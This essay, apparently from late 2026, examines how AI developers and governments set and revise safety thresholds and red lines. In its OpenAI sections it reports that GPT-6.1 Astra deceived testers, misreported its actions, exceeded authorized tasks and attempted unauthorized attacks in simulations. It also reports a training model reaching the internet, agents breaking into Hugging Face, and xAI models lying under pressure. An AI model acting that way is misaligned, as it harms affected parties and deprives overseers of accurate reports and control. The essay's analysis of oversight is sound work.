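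The UK government's AI Security Institute has since produced evidence on that main protection. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports the institute's finding that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations. OpenAI's own simulated test, modeled on the Hugging Face incident, had found no such attempts by Astra. The two results are compatible, since a model's behavior can differ between settings. Under the 2023 framework, though, OpenAI would have needed "dependable evidence" that a critical model does not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly tells it to. The institute's finding counts against that, and version 2 no longer states the requirement in those words.

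### GPT-6.1 Astra and the second stop

Later in September OpenAI stopped training again, this time much more broadly. On September 20 a research model in training got onto the internet when it was supposed to be offline. Mint reports that monitors flagged the access after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, reports that this suspension lasted 11 days. It also describes a new "Control Room" system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

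This is the closest OpenAI has come to the halt described in its framework, and an incident caused it. An incident probably makes a halt easier to bring about because it is over in hours and hard to deny. Nobody had to decide whether the model's abilities were "meaningful", and engineers could finish the repair in days.

On September 28 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. A different model was behind the September 20 incident. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. There was a trade-off, because the new model was less "lazy",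 or less likely to give up on hard tasks, and persistence can turn into overstepping. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further.

With this decision, OpenAI gave up a flagship product just before its annual developer conference. No capability threshold required it, since the problem was the model's behavior and OpenAI had already released a Critical model. OpenAI does not seem to have published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company set it before the tests or will apply it to the next model. Like Anthropic's delay in November, the decision went beyond what the company's published rules required.

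### New text and outside checks since

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI did not seem to have published a third version of the framework, but it had published parts of what one might contain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

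OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, is firmer. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access. These rules address the gap that Hugging Face exposed, because they apply before anyone considers a release. The wording on who decides is weaker than in version 2, which made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing the safeguards. OpenAI's determinations now "may be reviewed" with that group. This may only be loose drafting in a blog post, and the final framework should settle it.

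In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute also observes that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. It offers to help write best practice but is not trying to impose requirements.

On December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed capability limits that would bind other companies too, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time one of its models was about to pass a limit. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI's own pause had been costly, and that the company had paused without knowing whether rivals held themselves to similar standards.

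For the first limit, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which OpenAI says had become harder with Astra. They would define the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity scores over time, but outsiders can't check them because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

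## Telling a repaired threshold from a weakened one

Anthropic and OpenAI both presented their rewritten policies as improvements, and on some points they were right. OpenAI's 2023 method of scoring models with their safeguards on was flawed, and companies need to be able to correct such mistakes. But a company that changes its thresholds whenever it likes is not bound by them. Outsiders need to tell whether a change corrects a threshold or weakens it, usually from the company's published documents alone.

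All twelve company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include a provision for updating the policy. Of the eight other common elements the report lists, only two appear in every policy: safeguards on released models and some form of accountability. Eleven companies promise to protect model weights, but only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing.

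Companies' provisions for updating their frameworks differ widely. Naver, a South Korean internet company, says only that it will update its framework continuously. Microsoft discusses possible changes every six months and publishes the ones it adopts "where appropriate". Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, says a higher threshold would be justified by public evidence that more capable models can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. Its board must approve the change after hearing from outside advisers.

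In the passages that METR quotes, only Anthropic promises both to publish a new version before it takes effect and to keep a log of the differences. That promise can mean very little, since Anthropic announced the version that dropped its pause pledge on the day it took effect.

### Scoring the twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the same twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether a company states the greatest risk it will accept in each area of harm. Every company received a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. Commitments worded "we will" scored higher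 than those worded "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and OpenAI scored 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54. The gap between the best practices combined and the median company was largest in governance, at 75 percent to 20. Companies could borrow most of those governance practices from banks or airlines. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined reached only 39 percent, probably because nobody yet knows how to do much of it.

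The scores rate published documents, so a careful company that publishes little will do badly. A company can also score well with a precise threshold that is far too high. SaferAI chose the weights and a deliberately demanding standard, and it also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The ranking is therefore less useful here than the researchers' ability to apply the same criteria to two versions of one document. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points on several criteria.

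The researchers object that neither company clearly justified the changes. They accept that the original commitments may have been badly calibrated, and that a company can simplify its public text while improving what it does in private. They contrast both cases with Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge, which was a larger retreat but came with pages of public reasoning that critics could dispute.

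### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's most important change concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework described a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", relative to 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 replaces that baseline with "historical rates" and gives no figure. An assessor could count the faster years since 2024 as part of that history, which would make the threshold harder to cross as progress sped up. OpenAI avoids this problem by fixing its baseline at 2024.

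According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind also merged two cybersecurity thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one general description. It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and changed a promise that it "will" update its safety cases to a statement that it "may". A new provision lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

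As METR quotes Version 3.0, the threshold for biological and other weapons compares the harm with a baseline without generative AI, which should stay fixed as chatbots improve. But the SaferAI researchers report that Google DeepMind also assesses its thresholds relative to "widely available" models. If both comparisons apply, an assessor could choose between a fixed baseline and a moving one.

When METR made its comparison in December 2025, Meta's framework was still the "first iteration", so there was no revision to judge. But Meta's threshold can loosen without any change to the text. A model crosses it only if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, so once a rival releases a model with the same ability, Meta can argue that its own model is no longer unique. An outsider comparing successive versions of the framework would not detect this loosening.

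### Five tests of a revision

Five features make it easier for outsiders to judge a revision.

- The company publishes a log of what it changed and why, so that experts can dispute the reasons.
- It gives notice before the change applies, while an objection might still alter it.
- It revises the threshold before any model comes near it. Trial investigators name their main outcome before they see the data for the same reason.
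- It reports results under the old rule and the new one for at least one model, which shows whether the revision changed the verdict.
- Somebody outside the company judges whether the change is justified.

Companies will often be unable to revise a threshold early, because they learn that it is badly drawn only when a model gets close to it and they first have to apply it seriously. A late revision is suspicious but does not prove that the threshold was weakened, and double reporting then becomes the most useful check. If the model passes under both the old and new rules, the timing did little harm. If it fails the old rule and passes the new one, the public has to trust the company's reasons for the change, so it is worth bringing in an outside judge.

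Double reporting is harder when a company changes its response to meeting a threshold instead of the test for meeting it, but the company could still state what the old policy would have required. For example, when Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, it could have said what its 2025 policy would have required.

### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models and is one of the few developers to have published numerical thresholds. One of them used MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The testers ask a question in a setting that rewards a false answer, ask separately to find out what the model believes, and count how often the first answer contradicts the belief. xAI (2025) set a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 as a condition for releasing a system. It set another limit for dangerous biology and chemistry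 questions, of which a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20.

The company had already published specific capability thresholds in a draft framework in February 2025 and removed them from the final version in August. In between, it released Grok 4, which the SaferAI researchers note exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the model was released without a system card.

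The honesty threshold did not constrain xAI much at first. The company set it a little above the 43 percent dishonesty rate of its flagship, Grok 4, which was already on sale. A week after publishing the August framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a rate of 71.9 percent. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's explanation that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. xAI did not directly acknowledge that the model had failed its test.

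xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) presents the testing as following the company's framework. The Decoder reported rates of 49 percent for the version that reasons before answering and 46 percent for the other, which put the first within a point of the framework's limit of 1 in 2. xAI kept that limit when it reissued the framework in December, but it also allowed that the benefits of some releases might outweigh a bad result on one benchmark.

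The next result was much better, but xAI had changed the test. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports 27 percent on "a modified version" of the MASK questions. It compares this with 43 percent for Grok 4, the same figure as in November, and does not explain whether both models answered the same questions. If Grok 4 would have scored 30 percent on the modified set, the improvement was three points rather than sixteen.

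xAI (2026) then issued a framework, effective June 30, that contains neither the honesty limit nor the one for biology and chemistry. The table applies the five tests to the removal of the honesty limit.

| Test | What xAI did |
|---|---|
| Log with reasons | The new framework has no change log and does not mention the old limit |
| Notice | The framework has an effective date but mentions no earlier announcement |
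| Revision before a model nears the line | One model had exceeded the limit and another had come within a point of it |
| Results under both rules | There is no new limit to compare with, and xAI had already modified the test |
| Outside judge | The framework names none |

The 50 percent limit was a poor one, since a model that lies in 49 percent of such cases should probably not pass any test of honesty. xAI may have had good reasons to drop the limit. The latest published score was well under 50 percent, so there is no sign that the company dropped it to release a model that exceeded it. The new framework adds a full risk assessment at least once a year and covers harmful manipulation, which the December version did not treat as a main risk.

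xAI replaced a number that anyone could check with its own overall judgment of whether the risk is acceptable. In its framework, xAI promises to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but does not define any tiers. The same sentence appears word for word in a document that OpenAI published the month before, which then lists the tiers.

On the published evidence, this was a weakening, whatever the motive. A repair would have taken xAI little effort. It could have run Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 on both sets of questions, published the four scores, explained what was wrong with the original set, and chosen a lower limit. The company, now named SpaceXAI, does now keep change logs for its model cards. The log in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists a correction to the MASK results five days after release, but includes no explanation of the error. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has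 a section on "MASK-Rectified", so the test has probably changed again.

### OpenAI's rule for its own changes

OpenAI's companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Of the documents discussed here, it has the most detailed revision procedure. The Safety Advisory Group or any of several senior officials, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, may propose a change. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI must also reassess the whole document at least every 12 months.

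OpenAI promises a change log with justifications, which xAI's framework lacks, but it has up to 30 days after an update to publish one. It went from its first warning about Astra to the model's release in 27 days. At that speed, it could loosen a threshold, release a model under the new text, and explain the change afterwards without breaking the rule. The boards receive material changes "for oversight", which is weaker than approval, and OpenAI's staff decide what counts as material. The procedure doesn't require an outside judge or results under both the old and new versions.

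Some of the thresholds are also provisional. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. It says most of its loss-of-control tiers "may evolve substantially". Admitting this is better than false precision, and it warns readers not to rely on those tiers. The biology tier, by contrast, keeps the comparison with the tools of 2021.

The rule on justifications covers only this document. The duty to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI revises under a separate process that has no deadline for publishing its reasons.

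### Thresholds that start too weak

All five tests concern changes to a threshold, so a company could pass them indefinitely with a threshold that was far too lax from the start. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a version of this objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They write mainly about military uses of AI, but their argument applies to any threshold that developers set for themselves.

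Khlaaf and Myers West start from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods for analyzing the risks of nuclear power. Starr separated the job of estimating a risk, which belongs to experts, from the job of deciding how much risk to accept, which belongs to society through its political institutions. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over both jobs, that their frameworks do not justify their safety targets, and that competition with China has become an excuse for accepting more risk than the public agreed to.

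A comparison with engineering standards supports them. Industrial safety systems are graded into four "safety integrity levels" by how often they fail when needed. The strictest level allows a failure rate between 0.001 and 0.01 percent, and the most lenient allows 1 to 10 percent. xAI's old limit for biology and chemistry questions, just under 5 percent, would fall in the most lenient level. Engineers also assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail, whereas an attacker can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer in 14 attempts.

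The best reply is that writing a threshold down exposes both its weakness and any later change. Critics could attack xAI's honesty limit because it was a number, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise notes that an explicit risk tolerance makes later weakening visible. The five tests also leave a company free to tighten a bad threshold, which should meet few objections. Starr's approach needs estimates of how often things go wrong, which exist for power stations but hardly at all for AI catastrophes. Khlaaf and Myers West would also have evaluators judge each use of AI separately, but someone planning an attack with a general-purpose model will not keep to the assessed uses.

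This reply addresses the objection that stability is pointless, but not the objection that the wrong people are deciding. It also works only where a company has published something definite enough to criticize. All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they will accept in terms that outsiders can verify.

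## Red lines in international agreements and law

Outsiders can criticize a company that rewrites its own threshold, but they have no say in the decision. A line that several companies or governments share should be harder to move, for a reason the economist Thomas Schelling gave in the 1960s. In his work on military threats, he described salami tactics, in which an opponent advances in steps that are each too small to be worth a fight. His example was a child whose parent has told him to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and before long the parent is shouting at him not to swim too far out.

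The parent loses because they must decide at every small step whether this is the one to object to. An agreed line settles that question beforehand. When several parties share the line, each also knows that the others will recognize the same breach, so the first to object can expect support.

Schelling also noticed that a complete ban tends to hold better than a partial limit. The armies of the Second World War largely refrained from using poison gas on each other, without negotiating any limit. "No gas" was a simple rule, and allowing some would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. By this reasoning, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons should hold better than a limit on how capable an AI system may become, because capability increases by degrees and has no obvious place to stop.

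### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger starts

In an experiment motivated by climate change and published in 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much it matters whether people know where a danger begins. Students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four conditions. Each player had 20 chips to keep or contribute, ten worth 10 cents and ten worth €1. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, every member lost €15. Players could first propose targets and make nonbinding pledges.

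Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, and they did about as well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Those groups set ambitious targets, contributed much less, and almost always suffered the loss.

The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the group is contributing exactly that many, a player who holds one back loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, holding one back raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The player saves €1 and loses 20 cents on average, 15 from the added risk and 5 that the chip would have returned. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. So each player does better by holding back, even though everyone would gain if all the players contributed.

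A 2014 follow-up tested narrower ranges and found a sharp dividing line. Cooperation often succeeded when the uncertainty was small and nearly always failed when it was larger. With the payoffs above, the line is at a range of about 16 chips, where the expected loss from withholding one chip equals the amount saved. Cutting the range from 100 chips to 50 should therefore make almost no difference.

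Nobody knows at what level of ability AI becomes catastrophic, or whether there is a single such level. The experiments suggest that governments and companies will sign ambitious declarations and then do much less than they declared. They also suggest that improving tests of dangerous abilities may not increase cooperation until the tests are very good.

A game played by students for €15 is limited evidence about how AI developers would behave. The leading developers are few and can watch one another over years, which should make cooperation easier than it was in the game. But the students all accepted that crossing the threshold would hurt them, and AI developers do not agree on that.

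An agreement could partly get around the problem by attaching a known penalty to a known point. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed something similar in November 2026, arguing that companies should have to accept a set of safety principles to gain access to markets. If a company would lose the European market by exceeding an agreed limit without adequate safeguards, it would know exactly what triggered the penalty, even if nobody knew where the danger began. The countries imposing the penalty would still have to stay united, which is itself a collective action problem.

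### Beijing, Seoul and the Global Call

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and signed a statement proposing five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. No system should unduly increase its own power or substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers about whether it could cross the other lines.

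IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This requirement is stricter than anything in the company policies described above. The statement also calls for developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

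AI has arguably crossed the cyberattack line since then. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September the company released a model it classed as Critical in cybersecurity. The Beijing statement obliged nobody to react, because the scientists who signed it spoke only for themselves. It is useful as a dated record. Anyone can compare its wording with the systems of 2026 and see that leading researchers in both countries once thought such systems unacceptable.

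In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers each promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Most of the frameworks discussed so far follow this pattern. But the commitments let each company set its own thresholds. In 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the other signatories had no common threshold to hold it to.

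The Seoul text asks companies to set thresholds "with input from trusted actors", which is a weak requirement. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that when Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, Google alone had decided what the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it, and what to do next. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with a margin of safety. They do not think industry bodies can set them independently, since the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies' funding.

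The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". By mid-2026, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations supported it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security.

The organizers offer examples of red lines but endorse none, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats. Some of the examples are simple in the way Schelling admired. One would forbid handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, a principle that the United States and China have already accepted. Others would be much easier to erode in small steps. A proposed ban on mass manipulation covers systems whose persuasive powers "demonstrably exceed human expert levels". The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on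 whoever wants to enforce the ban, the reverse of the Beijing approach.

Leaving the lines open probably helped attract so many signatures. It also put off the hardest part of the work, and the deadline allowed only 15 months for it.

### Where the end-2026 deadline stands

By the end of November 2026, governments had not reached the kind of agreement the Global Call asked for and were not close to one. They had issued several declarations, but none sets a red line.

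| Date in 2026 | Initiative | Initial backing | What it does about lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 21 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 states and the European Commission | Asks UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds |
| November 9 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 6 states and 10 companies | Promises a common framework for evaluation and risk management |
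| November 23 | Bridgetown Call to Action | Issued at a summit hosted by Barbados and the UN | Asks for talks on a UN risk framework |

Norway and Finland led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland that calls for mandatory testing before deployment. Its most interesting idea is an institution that would call states together. Attending a meeting is a much smaller obligation for a government than stopping a company's work, so states could reasonably call one on suspicion alone. Companies' thresholds have held up better when the required response was easy to carry out, and this one might too, though so far the signatories have only agreed to explore the idea.

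OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that signed the Paris Call. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to maintain ways of shutting their systems down. But the call contains no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, as *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. According to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the common framework is to build on existing ones, so the companies' own thresholds could become the starting point.

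At the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, effectively setting a new deadline of late 2027, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The UN is therefore asking for something looser than the prohibition the red-line campaign wanted, and by a later date. Guterres has nonetheless argued that voluntary measures are not enough. In September, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quoted his warning that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses would not solve the problem.

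The history of talks on autonomous weapons suggests that 15 months was never realistic. Diplomats in Geneva began discussing these weapons in 2014, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended the talks to 2028. A ban on machines that kill people without human control should be one of the easier red lines to agree on, since most people can picture what it would ban.

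Governments also disagree about why AI is dangerous. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalls that many developing countries resisted language about AI safety during talks on an earlier UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact. They suspected that richer countries would use such language to keep a powerful technology to themselves, as they thought had happened with nuclear technology. Dwan now sees more agreement that the risks need managing. But a limit on capability would still preserve the gap between the few countries that have leading models and everyone else, unless it came with some way of sharing the benefits.

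Even with goodwill, somebody has to choose where to draw the line. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed this problem in London in December 2025. They thought any threshold for self-improvement would look arbitrary, because AI already helps to build better AI. They also expected governments and companies to claim that national security, particularly the race with China, justified only superficial human oversight. An arbitrary threshold can still work, just as a speed limit of 50 can be enforced even though 52 would have done as well. But speed limits work because the police enforce them, and nobody yet has that role for AI.

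### Compute thresholds

Diplomats have looked for red lines based on danger, but legislators have mostly set thresholds based on the number of mathematical operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) both use that number to decide which models or developers are subject to extra duties.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
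|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | More than 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning |
| What crossing it means | The law presumes "systemic risk", though the developer can argue otherwise | The developer must meet transparency duties, with more for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Who can move the line | The European Commission, if neither Parliament nor the Council objects | The state legislature, with yearly advice from a state department from 2027 |
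| Models below the line | The Commission can add them individually | Not covered |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Both laws allow developers to train models above the threshold but subject those who do to certain rules. This may be why the companies have tolerated the threshold.

Training compute is an unusually firm indicator, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and cannot easily dispute whether it exceeds a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations. But it is a poor guide to danger, and experts in the 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues rated it well below the other kinds of threshold. One reason is that as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025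 could be matched with 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and the later model would fall outside California's law while remaining above the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, developers with bigger budgets will push many unremarkable models over both thresholds.

So legislators have to keep updating the threshold, and the two laws handle this differently. To keep up with better algorithms and hardware, the Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, and it can apply the rules to a model that falls below it. This is quick and flexible, but it would also let the Commission raise the threshold under industry pressure, unless Parliament or the Council stopped it. California's threshold can change only through the ordinary, public legislative process, which protects it from quiet loosening but makes it likely to go out of date.

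### Duties to publish, follow and explain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most measures for managing AI risk are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about their compliance.

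California's law makes a developer's promise to follow its own framework legally binding until the developer changes the framework. The state attorney general could sue a developer that quietly ignored its framework, but a developer that openly rewrote it would only have to explain the change. The law therefore addresses the kind of drift that led to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, in which practice departs from written rules that are still in force, but not the kind seen at Anthropic, which changed the rules themselves.

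Like OpenAI's own rule for revisions, the 30-day period lets a company release a model under new terms before it explains them. A small amendment requiring companies to explain a change before relying on it would close this gap.

Companies also influence which of their promises the law covers. OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical level is not in the document it wrote for legal compliance. An attorney general might argue that the law covers this commitment anyway, but a company can strengthen its legal position by keeping its strongest commitments out of the compliance document.

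A legal duty to follow a framework may give companies a reason to make it vague, since nobody can sue them for breaking a limit the framework doesn't contain. xAI dropped its numerical limits six months after the California law took effect, which fits this incentive, though it may have had other reasons. The maximum fine is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company large enough to owe these duties, so companies seem likely to fear embarrassment and legal discovery more than the fine.

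The EU relies more on its regulator. Companies that sign its Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, must give the Commission their unredacted frameworks and a log of how and why each version changed. The public may see much less. The Code also requires outside evaluation of models, except for a model as safe as one already judged acceptable.

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring outside audits from 2028. Audits could provide someone with access to the documents and a duty to compare them, which the medical journals lacked. Their value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether auditors may judge the thresholds themselves as well as compliance with them. An auditor who can only confirm compliance would have to approve a company that followed a worthless framework. 2028 is also a long way off for companies that replace their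 leading models several times a year.

### Whether law stops reinterpretation

People can still reinterpret a legally binding red line, because someone has to decide how its wording applies to new cases. The AI Act, for example, does not state how much a company must change someone else's model before it becomes responsible for the result. The Commission's guideline sets the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model, and the Commission can revise it without going back to Parliament.

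Moving the decision to a regulator still helps. A regulator does not earn money from releasing the model, and it can demand documents that outsiders never see. It also has to treat companies alike, so loosening the rule for one means loosening it for all and hearing from the others. The commitments in the registered heart trials held under roughly these conditions.

However, regulators may relax a red line because they depend on the companies for much of their information and get used to new systems as everyone else does. Governments also want things from AI, and in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government was trying to move the line. A law enforced by that same government would have been little help, which is an argument for agreements among several governments, even though those are the hardest to reach.

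The participants in the London meeting suggested two steps that do not need a treaty. Regulators could begin by measuring whether companies keep to the limits they have already published, and developers could use cryptographic commitment. A developer would publish a digital fingerprint of a document, which reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed a single word. For example, OpenAI could publish the fingerprint of its pass marks for biology tests before it tests a model. It could later show the marks to an auditor, who could confirm that nobody had adjusted them after seeing the scores. The method would not show whether the marks were sensible, and it works only if the company has to reveal the document eventually. But it avoids the usual objection that publishing the details would help attackers or rivals, and an audit law like the one in Illinois could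 require companies to use it.

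## Recording predictions and alarm conditions

A red line needs several governments to agree, but anyone can write down what they expect AI to do next and how they would respond if it happened sooner. A dated record matters because once a model can do something, people tend to feel that they always expected it, and without the record nobody can show them otherwise.

### What an entry contains

A useful entry states a checkable expectation, a date, a probability, and the source that will settle the question. It also states what the writer would then believe or do. Suppose a policy adviser writes the following one. (She and her numbers are invented.)

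| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Written | December 1, 2026 |
| Expectation | The first randomized laboratory trial with at least 100 novices published by the end of 2027 will find that novices using an AI model complete a standard virology task at least twice as often as novices using only the internet |
| Probability | 10 percent |
| Reason | People find hands-on skill hard to learn from text |
| What settles it | The main result in the published report, as read by a colleague she names now |
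| If nobody publishes such a trial | The entry is void |
| If it happens | She stops counting lack of laboratory skill as a protection, and recommends strong safeguards for every model of that ability |
| If the trial finds less | She keeps her advice and lowers next year's probability |

The void clause prevents her from earning a good score just because nobody funded a trial. She names the colleague now so that she can't look for a more lenient reader later.

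Forecasters usually score such entries with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the trial finds a doubling, the adviser scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. If it finds less, she scores 0.01. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

A forecaster who gives an event a 10 percent chance gets a poor Brier score of 0.81 if it happens, even though such events should happen one time in ten. If she makes ten of these forecasts and one of the events happens, her average score is 0.09. Someone who answered 0 percent every time would average 0.10, so the Brier score barely separates a person who took a rare danger seriously from one who dismissed it. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them sharply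 because anyone who gave the event zero probability gets an infinite penalty.

Most public predictions have to be restated in testable terms before anyone can score them. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that phrase a testable definition and estimates about a 6 percent chance that the prediction comes true. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it should ideally have made intermediate predictions too, so that readers could check them sooner.

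*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a skeptic's forecast, has a similar gap. It predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027, beyond the hype-driven scariness already present in 2025. This sets 2025 as the baseline, but the forecast doesn't name anyone to judge what counts as scary. A reader who would have been scared in 2025 by AI agents breaking into a company on their own may think it routine by December 2027.

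Stating a numerical probability also makes a prediction easier to grade. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false, but notes that the uneven abilities of current systems make it hard to judge. Another forecaster, Aidan McLau, gave a 60 percent chance that a model from one OpenAI series would solve a famous open mathematics problem that year. None did, so his forecast has a Brier score of 0.36.

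### Forecasts beside outcomes

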